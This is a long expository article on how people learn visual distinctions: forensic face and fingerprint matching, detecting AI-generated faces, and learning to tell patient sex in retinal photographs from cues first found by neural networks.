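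Few researchers have tried to measure where learning would end. *The Curve Balls with Learning Curves*, an episode of the medical education podcast KeyLIME, discusses a systematic review of learning curves in simulation training in which only one study reported an asymptote. *Learning curves for point-of-care ultrasound image acquisition for novice learners* calls a plateau a "spurious limit" that learners may get past if the teaching changes. Researchers could test this by waiting until a group has levelled off, giving some of its members better feedback or different cases, and seeing whether they improve again. The studies of ankles, plaques and Pittsburgh residents did not try this.

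## Matching faces and fingerprints

Forensic examiners compare faces and fingerprints to decide whether two images come from the same person. Adults have looked at faces every day since birth, so their skill may have levelled off long before any training begins, whereas fingerprints are new to almost everyone. Short professional courses in comparing faces have mostly failed to make people more accurate, while fingerprint trainees improve a good deal in their first few months. But six minutes of better-chosen instruction seem to have helped people compare faces, so at least some of the courses probably failed because of what they taught, not because people had reached their limit.

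### Courses in comparing faces

It is hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. Both are in view, so people don't have to rely on memory, yet they typically get 20–30% of pairs wrong. Passport officers do about as badly, and more experienced officers are no more accurate.

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses that police forces, passport offices and similar agencies use. All 11 teach facial anatomy and tell trainees to compare faces feature by feature. The researchers then evaluated four of the courses by having trainees and control groups judge pairs of photographs before and after training. The control groups took unrelated courses or ones already known not to work.

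| Course | Trainees | Controls | Change in accuracy compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 students | 30 | None on three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 government staff | 42 | None on three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 police officers and staff | 20 | Gain on a standard matching test, none on a casework test |

The half-day course is the most convincing failure, because it had many trainees and they did this work for a living. Each test had only 20 pairs, so a gain of two or three percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but none of the three tests showed any sign of one. Even so, 93% of the trainees believed they had improved.

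The three-day course raised accuracy on the standard test, which uses good studio photographs, to 93%. The casework test paired a clear photograph with a poor one, such as a still from a security camera. After the course, the trainees scored 72% on that test and the student controls scored 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain enough detail for a feature-by-feature comparison to help.

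These courses included exercises with feedback but were mostly explanation, so they don't show what would happen if people practised on hundreds of labelled pairs.

### Six minutes on ears and freckles

The courses may also have failed because they taught trainees to compare every feature but not which ones were most reliable. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) analyzed professional examiners' earlier ratings of how similar 11 features looked in each pair of faces. They calculated how well the ratings for each feature predicted whether the two photographs showed the same person. The ratings for ears and facial marks, such as scars and freckles, were the best predictors. Novices said they relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

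The researchers then assigned 60 students at random to three groups. One studied slides about ears and facial marks for about six minutes, another studied slides about the mouth and face shape, and the third read about resolving conflicts. Each student judged 84 pairs beforehand and 84 different pairs afterwards. The first group's average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.88, a gain the researchers estimated at about half of the examiners' advantage over novices. The other two groups' averages did not change significantly.

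This is less impressive than it looks, because the control group happened to start at 0.87 and finished at 0.85. The trained students ended only 0.03 ahead, little more than one standard error. The result held when the researchers adjusted for each student's starting score, but the size of the benefit is uncertain with only 20 people in a group. Most of the benefit went to the weakest students. As with chick sexing, the teachers told novices where to look, though these novices already had a lifetime's experience of faces.

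### Do examiners learn their skill or bring it with them?

Professional face examiners are more accurate than untrained people. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave 20 difficult pairs of faces from an international proficiency test to examiners, novices, neural networks and "super-recognisers" (people with exceptional natural ability). Average AUC was 0.91 for 16 examiners, 0.88 for 37 super-recognisers, 0.88 for ten networks and 0.76 for 106 novices.

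The super-recognisers show that people can reach this level without professional training, so agencies might get accurate examiners just by hiring talented people. Examiners may also try harder. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or 26 minutes a pair. *Solving the Border Control Problem* describes an earlier study in which examiners beat students on all three tests. Colleagues from the same organisation had no experience of comparing faces, but examiners did not beat them on two of the tests, so students working for course credit may be a poor comparison group.

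The best argument for training is that examiners seem to work differently from people with natural talent. Super-recognisers were much more accurate than students after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, whereas examiners were more accurate than students only when they had 30 seconds. Turning the faces upside down also reduced examiners' accuracy less than novices'. *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*, from the UNSW Sydney Forensic Psychology Lab, attributes the advantage at longer viewing times to training in careful analysis of features. If agencies had just selected people who were naturally good with faces, examiners should have done well at two seconds too.

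Agencies could still have selected people for patience or attention to detail, and these traits would also show only when people had time to use them. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agreed with one another more and used the extreme ends of the answer scale less. They say that these habits fit the aims of forensic training, but that their study could not definitively test the role of training. Their data only weakly support the claim that the two groups are equally accurate. The median AUC was 0.93 for 57 examiners and 0.83 for 13 super-recognisers, and although this gap was not statistically significant, it is too large to count as evidence of equal accuracy.

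The six-minute experiment is better evidence that training contributes, because nobody had selected those students for talent or patience. But the three-day course did not give its trainees the examiners' distinctive habits. The trainees became no better at judging which features revealed identity, and they had as much trouble with upside-down faces as before. If examiners do learn their skill, they may learn most of it from years of supervised work. To find out, researchers would have to follow new examiners from their first day.

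### Fingerprint trainees and rare features

*The emergence of perceptual expertise with fingerprints over time* (Searston and Tangen, 2017) followed 24 new trainees in a fingerprint unit for a year and tested them every three months on four measures of expertise. The trainees improved on all four, mostly within the first three months. Because the study tested the same people each time, selection cannot explain the improvement. However, trainees who scored well early on also tended to score well at the end of the year, so employers could raise standards by selecting people as well as by training them.

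Although trainees improved within the first three months, it can take one to two years before a trainee may do casework unsupervised, according to *Using Highlighting to Train Attentional Expertise*. In a typical case, an examiner compares a clear inked print with a "latent" print from a crime scene, which is often smudged and incomplete.

A rule from probability theory might speed up the learning: the rarer a shared feature is, the more it raises the odds of a match. Suppose one print shows a feature that occurs on one finger in a hundred. If both prints are clear enough, a second print of the same finger will always show it too, but a print from somebody else has only a 1% chance of showing it. Finding the feature on both prints therefore multiplies the odds of a match by 100. A feature found on half of all fingers only doubles them.

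In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) spent five and a half minutes teaching people to look for rare features, such as a ridge that splits and then rejoins, rather than common ones, such as a ridge that splits in two. In their largest experiment, with 348 novices, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 in the trained groups, or from roughly 66% to 69% correct, and did not change in the untrained group. A smaller experiment also found a gain, but the 52 novices in a third experiment did not improve.

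The third experiment also included 52 professional examiners, whose d′ rose from 3.03 to 3.30 after the fingerprint module. It did not rise after a similar module about faces, so the gain was probably not due to repeating the test. The gain is surprising because these examiners had 13 years' experience on average, but they may never have learned to weigh features by rarity. However, each test had only 30 pairs, and examiners make so few errors that a few answers can noticeably change their d′. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* also notes that nobody knows the true rarity of fingerprint features, so teachers can only apply the rule approximately.

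The fingerprint rule closed less than a tenth of the gap between novices and examiners, so most fingerprint expertise must consist of something else. For faces, a few minutes of training on the right features may have closed half the gap, but that gap is much smaller. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) found that experts could match prints accurately even with little time and reduced visual information, and concluded that much of their skill does not depend on deliberate analysis. Face examiners show no advantage over novices at a glance. Practice may build rapid perception of unfamiliar kinds of images, such as fingerprints, but add little for faces because people already have so much practice perceiving them quickly.

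### Spotting computer-generated faces

Computer-generated faces pose a newer problem because people's experience with faces can mislead them. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 system trained to make faces that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. The training took about five minutes. People saw six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again.

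The trained and untrained groups below were separate, with 61 to 76 people in each. In one version of the test, people judged one face at a time, and in the other they picked the generated face from a pair.

| Group | Single faces (d′), untrained → trained | Pairs (correct), untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical observers | −0.49 → −0.07 | 42% → 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 → 0.74 | 54% → 64% |

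Without training, typical observers did worse than chance because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones. Their d′ of −0.49 means that they were detecting a real difference but misinterpreting it. If they had swapped all their answers, they would have got about 60% right. Training raised their average performance only to chance. They may have stopped trusting a misleading impression, or noticing a few visible flaws may have offset it.

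Gray and colleagues found that training helped both groups by a similar amount, within the margin of error. Trained people took nearly twice as long over single faces. The untrained groups were given no substitute lesson, which might have slowed them down too, so part of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully. The researchers did not retest anyone later, but they mention another study in which the effects of training lasted at least 20 days.

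A better generator can remove flaws that people have learned to spot. Gray and colleagues describe the same problem with passport photographs that blend two people's faces. Training worked when the blends had blurred hair and jawlines, but failed in a study that removed these faults and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin. In an earlier experiment, untrained super-recognisers detected StyleGAN2 faces at better than chance, but those tested by Gray and colleagues could not do so with its successor, StyleGAN3. StyleGAN3 is five years old, so even trained super-recognisers might score below 64% on the generated faces people now see online.

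A cue that comes from how generators work might stay useful longer than an error such as a stray tooth. Generated faces tend to be unusually average, which may be why people find them familiar and take them for real. *Too good to be true* (2026), by James Dunn and colleagues, reports that super-recognisers are aware of this averageness. Perhaps typical observers could learn to be suspicious of unusually average faces, which Gray and colleagues' training did not teach them to do.

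### A ceiling, poor instruction or a missing cue

People may gain little from training with faces because they are already near their limit, because the teaching is poor, or because the images lack the necessary information. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues raise the first possibility, since people see faces from birth and evolution has favoured those who recognise them well. But in everyday life people rarely compare two photographs of strangers, and they almost never find out whether they were right. They are also much better at identifying people they know, which suggests they could improve with strangers.

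Growns and colleagues came close to testing the quality of instruction separately. Their original module covered rare features of both faces and fingerprints, but it improved only fingerprint matching. When they added one slide with advice to look at ears and facial marks, accuracy improved on faces too. The result comes from a pilot study, but it suggests the original module failed on faces because of its content, not because people had nothing left to learn.

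Missing information most likely explains the poor results with blended photographs that have no visible faults, and perhaps those on the casework test. It doesn't fully explain errors in ordinary face matching, because forensic laboratories, where several people worked on each decision, reached an AUC of 0.97 on the proficiency test. The images therefore contained evidence that most individuals missed. Limits still differ between people. UNSW (2023) reports that super-recognisers had an average error rate of 20% when matching passport photographs to selfies, and that even the best had an error rate of 8%.

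To distinguish the three explanations, researchers could have people practise on thousands of labelled pairs until they stopped improving, then test them on new faces. If neither examiners nor networks could tell which test pairs matched, the cue would probably be missing. If either could, the researchers could show half of the learners which features to use. An improvement in that group would suggest that the earlier instruction was poor. A ceiling on what people can learn would be the best explanation only if several kinds of instruction all failed and the same methods worked on something unfamiliar, such as fingerprints.

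## Patient sex in retinal photographs, a distinction found by a neural network

Fingerprint trainees learn from examiners who already have the skill, but nobody knew how to tell a man's retina from a woman's when a neural network found a difference in 2017. Doctors had looked into the eye for more than 150 years without noticing one. Two research groups have since tried to teach people to see it. In the more successful attempt, about 15 minutes of training raised people's accuracy at picking the man's photograph out of a pair from chance to 66%. They were roughly as accurate as the small network their teachers had used to find the clues, but far less accurate than the best networks.

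### The discovery

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. The macula, the area of sharpest vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex, using photographs from 284,335 patients. The patients came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes. On photographs of 13,025 other patients from the same two sources, the network distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97.

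The researchers trained smaller networks that produce a heat map with each prediction, to find out where in the photograph the information was. Eye doctors looked at 100 of the maps for sex without knowing what was being predicted. They agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78% and the vessels in 71%. The maps are little help to a learner, because the disc and the vessels are the most prominent things in the picture and the maps don't show what differs about them between men and women. The smaller networks were also less powerful than the one that reached 0.97, and may have relied on different clues.

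Other groups have since built networks that do nearly as well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, describe one that doctors built without writing code, using Google's automated software and 173,819 UK Biobank photographs. Its AUC was 0.93, and it classified 86.5% of single photographs correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which uses a different camera, it got 78.6% right. Many of those patients had disease at the fovea, and among the rest it got 85.4% right. Different networks can therefore tell the sexes apart, in photographs from different cameras.

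A network can still pick up something other than anatomy. Eye doctors who tried to explain the original result even suggested traces of mascara. That is more plausible than it sounds, because Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, found that a network for detecting low haemoglobin in photographs of the outside of the eye responded to eyeliner. But researchers have measured differences in the retinal tissue itself, so at least part of the signal is anatomical.

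### An online quiz

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs. It identified the patient's sex correctly in 82.9% of single photographs, and they used it to test ideas about how male and female retinas differ. One idea was that women's retinas might have a patchwork, because most women have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one of them off at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they would have no patchwork. But the network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it can't have needed the patchwork to recognise a woman's eye.

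The researchers also covered parts of photographs with grey squares to see where this changed the network's answer. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and in about half, so did covering the centre of the macula. The researchers could see no structural difference between the sexes there. They marked the fovea and disc by hand in 15,000 photographs, but their positions and sizes did not separate the sexes. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, the researchers noticed a difference in the angles between the vessels that leave the disc.

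They built an online quiz around the angle that was easiest to judge, between the upper and lower veins on the nose side of the disc. People read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then judged 50 more without it. They averaged 54% correct, and eye doctors did no better than anyone else. (The paper gives the total as 210 people but lists 30 eye doctors and 190 others.)

The best scores were around 70%, which could be due to luck rather than some people having learned the task well. If 210 people each judge 50 photographs and all have a true accuracy of 54%, the best of them should score about 70% by chance.

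The rule may have been hard to apply. In one photograph that people always got wrong, it was unclear whether the middle vein was the upper or the lower one. The researchers had also increased the contrast of their photographs, which evened out the colours. They believed this was why they did not find the colour difference between the sexes that an earlier study had found. As they found no difference, the quiz taught people nothing about colour.

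### Fourteen hypotheses from a small network

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues proposed studying a network as scientists study nature. Researchers look at pictures of what the network responds to, guess how male and female retinas differ, and test the guesses on new photographs.

They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Poplin and colleagues had used about 500 times as many. They mirrored the right eyes so that every photograph looked like a left eye. On unseen photographs, the network's AUC was 0.66 for those from a public collection and 0.73 for those from Vancouver General Hospital. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

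Heat maps again highlighted the disc and vessels, and to some extent the fovea. A second, more informative technique used software to change a photograph little by little until the network's "male" or "female" response was as strong as possible. In the "male" versions, thick tubes like blood vessels appeared and the disc became sharper and more prominent, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. The researchers derived 14 hypotheses from these pictures, all versions of the idea that the vessels and disc are more prominent in men.

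They first tested all 14 features on 100 new photographs, measuring each with software and hand-marked outlines. By their count, nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five passed again. The table gives the size of each difference as the gap between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex. This is the d′ that someone could reach by using that measurement alone.

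| Feature | First test, 100 photographs | Second test, 400 photographs | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branches in the vessels of men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More nodes, where vessels split, meet or end, in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total length of vessels in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
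| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the whole retina in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quarter on the temple side in men | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |

The second test was worth doing, because the differences in the vessels that passed it had shrunk by about 70%. A first test on so few photographs will exaggerate whatever passes it. (The count of nine is also slightly off. The first test produced ten results with p below 0.05, and the second left out one of them, the share of the macula that vessels cover.)

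The evidence for the five surviving features is weaker than passing two tests suggests. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. That is reasonable when researchers have stated the direction beforehand, but with two-sided tests only three of the five would have passed the second time. The 500 photographs used in the two tests came from only 367 patients, so some patients contributed both eyes. If the tests treated these as independent, the p-values are too small. Three of the features (the number of branches, the number of nodes and the total length) describe the same network of vessels, so they are closer to one finding than to three.

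These tests, too, show only that men's and women's retinas differ in ways the pictures suggested, not that the network uses those differences. The researchers could have tested this by altering only the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changed. Whether the network uses the differences doesn't matter to someone who just wants to learn to tell the photographs apart, but it does matter for the claim that people learned the features the network uses.

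### Fifteen minutes of teaching

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists (eye doctors) and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. On each trial, participants saw a man's retinal photograph beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs without feedback, had the lesson, and judged 100 pairs again. The lesson began with a short presentation describing and illustrating the features. Participants then practised on 50 pairs, with the right choice highlighted after each answer.

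| Share of pairs correct | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did significantly better than chance. Afterward, both had improved by about 14 percentage points. The study had no untrained control group, but people who start at chance and get no feedback are unlikely to improve that much by taking a test twice.

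The doctors' years of looking at retinas gave them no measurable advantage. The two groups' final scores were close enough to rule out, within the margin of error, a lead of more than about two points for the doctors. During practice, the doctors did slightly worse than the non-experts, perhaps because they paid attention to signs of disease, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.036). To explain why the doctors had no advantage, Delavari and colleagues cite chick sexing, where the hard part seemed to be finding the feature. But instructed novices got 84% of the chick pictures right, whereas here even people who knew what to look for got a third of the pairs wrong.

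The spread of the scores suggests that the lesson led people to apply much the same rule. If everyone had been guessing before the lesson, luck would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, but it was 6.5 among the doctors and 8 among the others. Some people had probably followed a hunch that happened to be right, and others one that was backwards, like the observers who found computer-generated faces more convincing than real ones. After the lesson, the standard deviation was about 4 points in both groups, no more than luck would produce, so there is no sign that some people had learned the task much better than others.

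This may also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. They had tested people's general ability to recognise unfamiliar objects, to see whether it predicted who would learn. People with more of this ability were more accurate during practice, although among the doctors the link depended largely on one person. The ability wasn't related to how much people improved on the main test. The researchers suggest that it helps only while people are getting feedback. But if final scores differed only by luck, there was little for any ability to predict.

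The same lack of variation makes it hard to say what longer training would achieve. The appendicitis students and hip-fracture novices practised for hundreds of trials, and the best of them did much better than the average. Nobody seems to have given people that much practice with retinal photographs.

### People and networks compared

The table converts all the results to d′, assuming that nobody leaned towards one answer.

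| Network or group of people | Reported result | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | AUC 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | AUC 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Dieck and colleagues' network | 82.9% of single photographs | 1.9 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, Vancouver photographs | AUC 0.73 | 0.86 |
| The same network, public collection | AUC 0.66 | 0.58 |
| People after Delavari and colleagues' lesson | 66% of pairs | 0.58 |
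| People after Dieck and colleagues' tutorial | 54% of single photographs | 0.20 |

The rows come from different sets of photographs, so small gaps between them mean little. The small network, for example, scored 0.58 on one set and 0.86 on another. The people Delavari and colleagues taught seem to have done about as well as this network, and both seem to have done much worse than the strongest networks.

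A d′ of 0.58 would give about 61% correct on photographs seen one at a time, as a doctor would normally see them. People might do worse than that, because it is easier to tell which of two retinas has more prominent vessels than to judge one alone. That difference could also explain part of the gap between the two teaching experiments, since the online quiz showed one photograph at a time.

In both experiments, people practised on 50 examples with feedback, and the only intended difference was the explanation they received. People who took the online quiz were given a poor rule and learned very little, which suggests that 50 labelled examples were not enough to teach the distinction. Much of the improvement in Vancouver therefore probably came from the better explanation, though the photographs, participants and setting also differed. Neither experiment included a group that received labels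 without an explanation, so neither shows how much people could learn from labels alone.

Delavari and colleagues write that the similar scores are "consistent with the idea" that people adopted "all the knowledge leveraged from the CNN", their neural network. If this means that people learned everything the network had learned, the scores are weak evidence for it, because two observers can be equally accurate while relying on different clues. A better test would be whether people and the network make the same mistakes on the same photographs, as novices and professionals did in the chick study. Delavari and colleagues report no such comparison. Dieck and colleagues made a similar one in their quiz and found no significant correlation between people's confidence and their network's.

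The claim could also mean only that people made full use of the features the researchers had got from the network. That is much more plausible. Independent pieces of evidence combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if the five features were independent, a perfect observer who used all of them would reach

d′ = √(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.55

or about 65% correct in pairs. Because the vessel measurements overlap, the true figure is probably lower. If they amount to three separate features (nodes, coverage of the upper quarter and brightness around the disc), it is about 0.43, or 62%. People scored 66%, so they seem to have extracted at least as much from the photographs as the measurements did. On this calculation, their accuracy was low because the clues were weak, and not because they had trouble seeing or using them.

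People may have used more than the five features. They might judge the prominence of vessels better than the software that traced them, or the 50 practice pairs might have taught them something that nobody had put into words. The test photographs may also have been easier than those in the second round of measurements. The main paper does not give the source of the photographs for the lesson and the tests.

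The source of the photographs also affects how to interpret the practice scores, which were well above the final ones. The non-experts' 80% corresponds to a d′ of 1.2, twice what they achieved on the test that followed. If the practice pairs were as hard as the test pairs, people lost half of their skill within minutes of the feedback ending, which would be a bad sign for retention. More likely, the practice pairs were easier. They may have come from the first round of measurements, whose 100 photographs would have made exactly 50 pairs and showed three or four times as large a difference between men's and women's vessels as the second round. In that case, the final 66% is the better estimate of what people learned. Delavari and colleagues did not retest anyone later, so nobody knows whether even that much skill lasted until the next day.

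### Explaining the stronger networks

Delavari and colleagues found only weak clues, perhaps because their network was weak. One way to find stronger clues is to measure the retina without a network. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that combines 42 measurements of a retinal photograph. Thirty-six measure colour in nine places, and the rest describe the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the position of the fovea relative to it. The group's earlier work had found that women's discs are more oval, their vessels are closer to the fovea, and the tissue around their discs is greener.

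The paper reports that the formula was 80.4% accurate in 1,653 healthy eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima, compared with 97% for AI, but both numbers appear to be AUCs rather than percentages of correct answers. The formula scores each eye from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, each with a standard deviation of 0.23. These figures give a d′ of about 1.26, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.81 but only about 74% correct on single photographs.

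This is roughly twice the d′ of the people in Vancouver, and it comes from colours, angles and shapes that all have names. The formula is a weighted sum, so in principle people could learn it by reweighting. It is less certain that they could see each feature well enough, because the colour differences may be small compared with the variation between eyes or cameras, and software measures colour far more precisely than people do. Nobody seems to have tried to teach people the full set of features.

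The formula based on the 42 measurements is still much less accurate than the strongest networks. Some of the gap may come from differences in the photographs, since nobody has tested the formula and the original network on the same ones. But Yamashita and colleagues accept that their measurements may not capture every difference between the sexes, and say that the features behind the AI's predictions remain elusive.

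Lang and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from UK Biobank retinal photographs, with an AUC of 0.94, and tried to explain how it did so. They then trained an image generator to redraw each photograph so that the network's prediction was nearly the same for the copy as for the original, which forces the generator to represent whatever the network relies on. The generator has thousands of internal settings that each control some aspect of the picture. Software varied each one and kept those that often changed the network's prediction. For each of these settings, experts could watch a retina change in one respect while the prediction shifted from female to male.

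This is a better test of what the network uses than Delavari and colleagues' measurements, because it changes the picture and records how the network responds. The clearest result for sex was that when blood vessels in the choroid, a layer behind the retina, became more visible, the network's prediction shifted towards "male". The researchers say earlier studies had suggested the opposite, and think that short-sightedness or pigmentation in this group of patients might explain the result.

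The result nevertheless fits well with the other two studies. Tissue around the disc generally looks redder when the choroid shows through, and Yamashita and colleagues found it less green in men. Delavari and colleagues converted their photographs to grey and found it darker in men. The standard conversion gives green the most weight, so less green means a darker grey. Three groups may therefore have found the same difference by different methods, in British, Japanese and Canadian patients. If so, the colour around the disc would be a good feature to teach.

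In some of their tasks, Lang and colleagues also found changes that experts could see in the animations but could not clearly describe or explain. They do not report how many of these changes concerned sex. One expert in each field chose the changes for the panel to discuss, partly because they were easy to see, so the published examples probably make the networks' clues seem easier to describe than they are. Changes that people can see but not describe are natural candidates for perceptual training.

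Other clues may be invisible to people. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it still classified the patient's sex correctly in 77% of them. They suggest that it was detecting slight differences in brightness that people probably can't see. This is possible, but the specialists had rejected any photograph too unclear to rule out microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the smallest vessels), a strict standard that about a third of all photographs failed. Many of the rejected ones could still have shown the colour around the disc and the course of the large vessels. The researchers could have tested their suggestion by asking people trained on clear photographs to judge patients' sex from the rejected ones.

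The Vancouver group later applied its method to people with diabetic eye disease in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). The better of two small networks reached an AUC of 0.75. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, whereas the maps for healthy eyes had highlighted similar areas in both sexes. The researchers suggest that the disease may affect men and women differently, but say the specific features are still unclear. This time they did not derive measurable hypotheses from the maps or try to teach anyone to make the distinction.

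No published experiment appears to have trained people on clues from one of the strong networks. An obvious place to start would be to use Lang and colleagues' altered photographs to show learners a more male and a more female version of the same retina. Everything else would stay the same, so learners could see exactly what to attend to. They would then have to practise on real photographs, because the generator sometimes produces unrealistic images and because real men and women differ in many other ways that could hide the clue.

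## How far the cases bound what people can learn from a machine

Patient sex in retinal photographs seems to be the only visual distinction that people have learned to see after a network found it. In the other training studies, experts could already make the distinction. The table compares the main results. Scores are d′ unless marked otherwise, and the conversions assume that nobody favoured one answer.

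| Task | Practice | Teaching or feedback | Before → after | Experts or model | Tested on new images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexing chicks from pictures | None | One page of instructions | 0.5 → 2 | Professionals 1.2 | No | Not tested |
| Hip fractures | 1,280 views | Answer, plus location after errors | 0.3 → 2.6 | Radiologists and residents 3.1 | Yes | Not tested |
| Appendicitis | 800 trials | Answer and location | Not tested → 1.2 | Radiologists 2.9 | Yes | Not tested |
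| Appendicitis | 800 trials | Answer only | Not tested → 0.5 | Radiologists 2.9 | Yes | Not tested |
| Lung tumours | 720 pairs | Answer and location | 0 → 0.8 | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| Calcifications in mammograms | 150 trials | Answer and location | 2.8 → 4.6 hits | Not tested | Yes | No measurable loss after six months |
| Conspicuous breast cancers | About 600 trials | Answer only | Not given → 2.5 | Radiologists 1.9, other images | Partly | Not tested |
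| Breast cancer with and without a lesion | 6,480 trials | Answer only | 0.27 → 0.38 | Radiologists 0.59 without a lesion | Yes | 0.26 after about a week |
| Heart traces, 15 diagnoses | About 90 minutes | Answer and key features | 54% → 86% | Residents 76% | Yes | About a third of the advantage after a year |
| Matching faces | None | Six minutes of slides | 1.3 → 1.7 | Examiners 1.9, other pairs | Yes | Not tested |
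| Patient sex in retinal photographs | 50 pairs | Presentation, then answers | 0.1 → 0.6 | Best network 2.7 | Yes | Not tested |

Each final score is a lower bound on what people can learn, except the chick result, which comes from the same pictures that produced the rule. Most of the scores come from tests within a day of the last practice, so it is unclear how much of the skill would last.

### What made learning fast

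People learned fastest when a teacher could tell them where to look and what to look for. The rows of the table differ in too many ways to prove this, but the two appendicitis groups used the same images and differed mainly in whether an arrow marked the evidence. Marking the evidence does not always help. Marris and colleagues found no benefit for liver ultrasound, where the evidence lies in several places. Marking is also not always necessary, since labels were enough for conspicuous breast cancers.

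The strength of the cue determines how many labelled examples a learner needs, even in the best case. Imagine a learner who already attends to the right feature, measures it perfectly in every image and remembers every result. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of image, this learner needs roughly

n = 16/d′²

images of each kind, where d′ is the separation that the feature alone provides. A feature with a d′ of 2 takes about four images of each kind. The best of the retinal features that passed both tests had a d′ of 0.30 in the second, so it would take about 180, and people practised on only 50 pairs.

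Learning is harder when the learner doesn't know which feature matters. With 50 images of each kind, the measured difference in any feature has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. If 50 irrelevant features vary independently, about seven will seem to differ by 0.3 standard deviations or more in either direction by chance. A short explanation rules out most of these irrelevant features, so it should help most when the cue is weak.

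A weak cue doesn't fully explain why the novices at York learned so little about mammograms without a visible lesion. By the same formula, the imaginary learner needs about 46 images of each kind to learn a signal with a d′ of 0.59. The novices saw 1,944 lesion-free mammograms from women with cancer and 2,592 normal ones, more than 40 times that minimum. Real people can't measure and remember as well as the imaginary learner, but with that many images, the novices were probably attending to the wrong things or unable to keep track of the right one.

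The examples also have to vary and to resemble the images learners will see later. Chen and colleagues' second group practised on 62 hard hip X-rays and did badly on an ordinary mixture. Easy examples can mislead people too. Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, asked people to pick the cancerous white blood cell from a set of three, in 60 trials that ran from easy to hard. The largest cell was the right choice in nine of the first ten trials but in only 33% of the second half, no better than picking at random. Some people got feedback only on those first ten trials. That feedback supported the rule "pick the largest", and they got none later to show them that the rule had stopped working.

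### Differences between learners

Smithson and colleagues asked whether people with good general object-recognition ability learn medical images faster. Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, describe this ability as the capacity to tell similar-looking objects apart, such as two species of bird. Researchers usually measure it with invented objects so that nobody benefits from experience. In the blood-cell study, people memorised six computer-made figures and later picked them out from similar ones. They also judged whether two objects shown one after the other were the same.

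In the first experiment, 80 people saw 12 labelled cells and then got feedback on ten trials. Their object-recognition ability barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.03). In the second, which had two groups of 122, the correlation was 0.11 with feedback on ten trials and 0.26 with feedback on all 60. The researchers suggest that people who get continuous feedback give up simple rules and start comparing each cell with ones they remember, which draws on object-recognition ability.

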